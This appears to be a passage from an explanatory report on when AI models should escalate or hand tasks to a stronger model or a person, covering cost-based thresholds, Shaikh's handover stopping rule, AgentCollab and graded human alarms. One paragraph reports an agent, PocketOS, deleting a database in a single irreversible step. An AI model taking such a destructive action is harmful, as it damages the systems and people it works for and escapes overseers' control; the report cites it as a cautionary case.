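According to the fitted line, a model with a threshold over 100% would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. The prompts in this test did not mention costs, so a threshold of 53% is not wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could get far fewer escalations without changing its instructions. Model size did not predict caution either, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT model was less cautious.

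The researchers also removed the clues and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. These estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some Wikipedia comments.

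Next, the researchers told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. The table shows how often each model made the better choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 62% | 65% |
| With the costs | 64% | 76% |
| With more reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| With both | 79% | 87% |

Stating the costs helped Qwen little unless it could also reason before choosing. Fine-tuning helped more. The researchers trained Qwen on worked answers that copied the accuracy from the prompt, calculated the expected cost of acting and compared it with the cost of escalating. Qwen then made the right choice almost every time, including on film preferences, which were not in its training data.

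This score is impressive, but it covers only the easier half of the problem, because the prompt supplied the chance of being right and the model only had to do the arithmetic. When the researchers removed that information, the score fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when an error counted as four times as bad as escalating. The model still calculated correctly, but it made up the chance of being right, usually between 75% and 85%. All eight models are small or no longer current, so their thresholds are weak evidence about today's best agents. The method for measuring the thresholds is more useful, because a company can repeat it on whichever model it plans to use.

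### Handing over to a stronger model

An agent's chance of success changes as it works, so it has to decide repeatedly whether to continue. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as a stopping problem, in which a small, cheap model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and may hand the task to a larger model at any point.

Let *b* be the current chance that the small model's finished answer will be right, and *q* the chance that the large model's will be. A wrong answer costs *L*, a handover costs *γ*, and each further step by the small model costs *κ*. With *T* steps in total, the expected cost of handing over at step *t* is *γ* + (1 − *q*)*L*. The expected cost of finishing is (*T* − *t*)*κ* + (1 − *b*)*L*. Handing over is cheaper when *b* is below

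*q* − *γ*/*L* + (*T* − *t*)*κ*/*L*.

In Shaikh's main example, a task has 40 steps and the large model is right 90% of the time. A wrong answer costs $1, a handover 15 cents and each step 0.2 cents. The small model should hand over when its chance of being right is below about 83% at the first step, 79% halfway through and 75% at the end. If that chance is 80%, finishing the task itself costs an average of 27.8 cents from the first step but only 20 cents from the last. Handing over costs an average of 25 cents at any step, including the risk that the large model fails, so it is worthwhile at the first step but not at the last.

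This formula compares handing over now with finishing alone, but leaves out the option of taking another step and then deciding. Suppose one step remains, the small model has a 60% chance of success, and that step is equally likely to raise the chance to 90% or lower it to 30%. Waiting is better even though the average chance stays at 60%, because the small model can act on the result. At 90% it can answer at an expected cost of 10 cents, and at 30% it can hand over for 25. Waiting therefore costs 17.7 cents on average, including the step, compared with 25 for handing over immediately.

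In Shaikh's simulation, the best policy often waits for more evidence. Its threshold rises only from 2% to 8% during the run, then jumps to 75% at the last step, when no more evidence can arrive. This policy handed over 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right. The simpler formula, which ignores the value of waiting, handed over 68% and got 93.4% right. Most of its handovers came at the first step, because the small model started with a 60% chance of success, below the 83% threshold.

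The best threshold can fall during a run as well as rise. When Shaikh made each step ten times as expensive, the best threshold stayed near 100% for the first 20 steps, fell to about 20% near step 37 and then rose again, so no single confidence level would have suited the whole run.

Waiting does little harm in this model because a mistake has no consequences until the final answer. That assumption is reasonable for a language model writing text, but not for an agent that can act on other systems. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in one step. Before an irreversible action, an agent should account for the damage the action might do, and so require much more confidence than Shaikh's schedule does.

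### Why a better estimate matters more than a better rule

Shaikh argues that working on the estimate of success will usually help more than working on the decision rule. A wrong estimate matters only when the estimate and the true chance are on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 75%, the true chance is 70% and the estimate is 80%. The small model finishes the task at an expected cost of 30 cents, when handing over would have cost 25. The loss is 5 cents, and it can never exceed the 10-point error multiplied by the $1 cost of a wrong answer, which is 10 cents.

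This limit applies when the threshold is set where finishing and handing over cost the same. With a badly placed threshold, a tiny error in the estimate can cause a large loss. If the threshold were 50% at the last step, a small model with a 49% chance of being right and an estimate of 51% would answer at an expected cost of 51 cents instead of handing over at 25. The threshold rule therefore matters too, but a designer can find a good one fairly easily. In the simulation, a constant threshold that Shaikh had tuned got 95.8% right with the same amount of computation as the best moving one.

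Bad estimates did more harm. When Shaikh made 30% of the small model's failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. Handovers fell from 47% of tasks to 37%, because the model's confidence estimates were high on tasks it got wrong. Changing the threshold cannot separate those failures from real successes.

Shaikh uses "calibration" to mean how close the estimate is to the best one the evidence allows, which includes discrimination. Shaikh therefore recommends improving the Brier score, which rewards both discrimination and calibration in the usual, narrower sense. Hathidara's training against the final outcome used this kind of reward.

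### A small test with real models

Shaikh also tried the idea on 257 short Python tasks, using two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 62% of the tasks, and the 7-billion-parameter model solved 81%. The larger model solved 54 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed. Neither model solved the other 43, so no handover rule could have helped with those.

A statistical model used the small model's token probabilities to estimate how likely the answer was to succeed. The estimate's AUROC rose from 0.51, no better than chance, near the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. Stopping early therefore saves computation but relies on weaker evidence, as a faster alarm does.

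With a threshold of 50%, the small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. Together, the two models solved 75% of all tasks. They generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model working alone, because it abandoned many bad answers early. Letting the small model finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over took 43% more tokens to reach about the same accuracy. These savings are promising, but each token from the large model takes more than four times as much computation as one from the small model.

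Shaikh published three predictions before the test. The results confirmed that handing over during an answer would beat waiting for the end, and that the estimate would improve as the answer progressed. Shaikh did not test the third, that the advantage would shrink as calibration got worse. The test used a constant threshold, so there is no evidence from real models that a moving threshold does better or that the value of waiting is as large as the simulation suggests.

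*AgentCollab* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler signal for longer tasks. After each step, the small model writes a short assessment and marks whether it is making progress. If it is not, a large model takes over for a few steps and then returns control. Repeated failures lengthen the takeovers from four steps to six, then eight, up to a maximum. On a set of difficult web searches in Chinese, the small model alone answered 18.3% correctly and the large one 34.6%. Together they reached 33.9% and took about a quarter less time than the large model alone. Switching between the models at random reached 22.3%.

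Some of that gain may come from the large model also planning the task at the start. Gao and colleagues' comparison also does not show how often the small model was in fact stuck when it handed over. But false alarms do less harm here than they would with a person. An unnecessary handover wastes some computation, but it does not make the large model more likely to ignore later requests, as it might a person.

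### Alternatives to a single alarm

When the recipient is a person, designers can replace the single alarm with a continuous display of how hard the system is working. In the opening example, a gauge would show both the slow problem and the fast one long before the correction reached 80%. But the person would have to check the gauge at least once a minute, because a correction that is normally around 40% and can grow by 20 points a minute may reach 60% within a minute, when only two minutes remain. That means checking at least 480 times in an eight-hour shift and almost always seeing nothing unusual. A background cue that people can feel or hear would require less attention, but they might stop noticing it.

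Graded alerts interrupt people only when there is some reason to. The detector described earlier gives 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. If a stricter threshold would catch 5 of the real problems with 10 false alarms, the designer could make those 15 alarms urgent and turn the other 93 into quiet notices. One urgent alarm in three would then be right, compared with one alarm in twelve before. Manzey and colleagues recommend such "likelihood alarms" for situations where people cannot check an alarm themselves, and cite evidence that these alarms improve decisions.

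The recipient has to learn what each level means and still deal with the quiet notices. In this example, the notices flag 4 of the 9 real problems, but only about 4% of the notices are right, so people will probably stop reading them. The levels must also look and sound different enough to tell apart when it matters, and the ATR's graded ice alerts were weak in this respect.

Another option is to fit the threshold to the case. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 care providers worked with a monitor's default thresholds and 15 with thresholds adjusted to the patient's condition. The adjusted monitors sounded fewer alarms, and staff responded to a larger share of them. But someone has to make those adjustments and repeat them when the patient's condition changes.

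A signal based on the rate of change can give the person a time instead of a percentage. "About two minutes left" is easier to act on than "80% of control authority" because the person can compare it with how long a takeover will need. But the estimate may jump. In the earlier example with five readings, the display would have shown 60 minutes, then 8 a minute later, then 2 a minute after that. Someone who has often seen such drops reverse may wait for the next reading before acting, which here would use up the only minute left.
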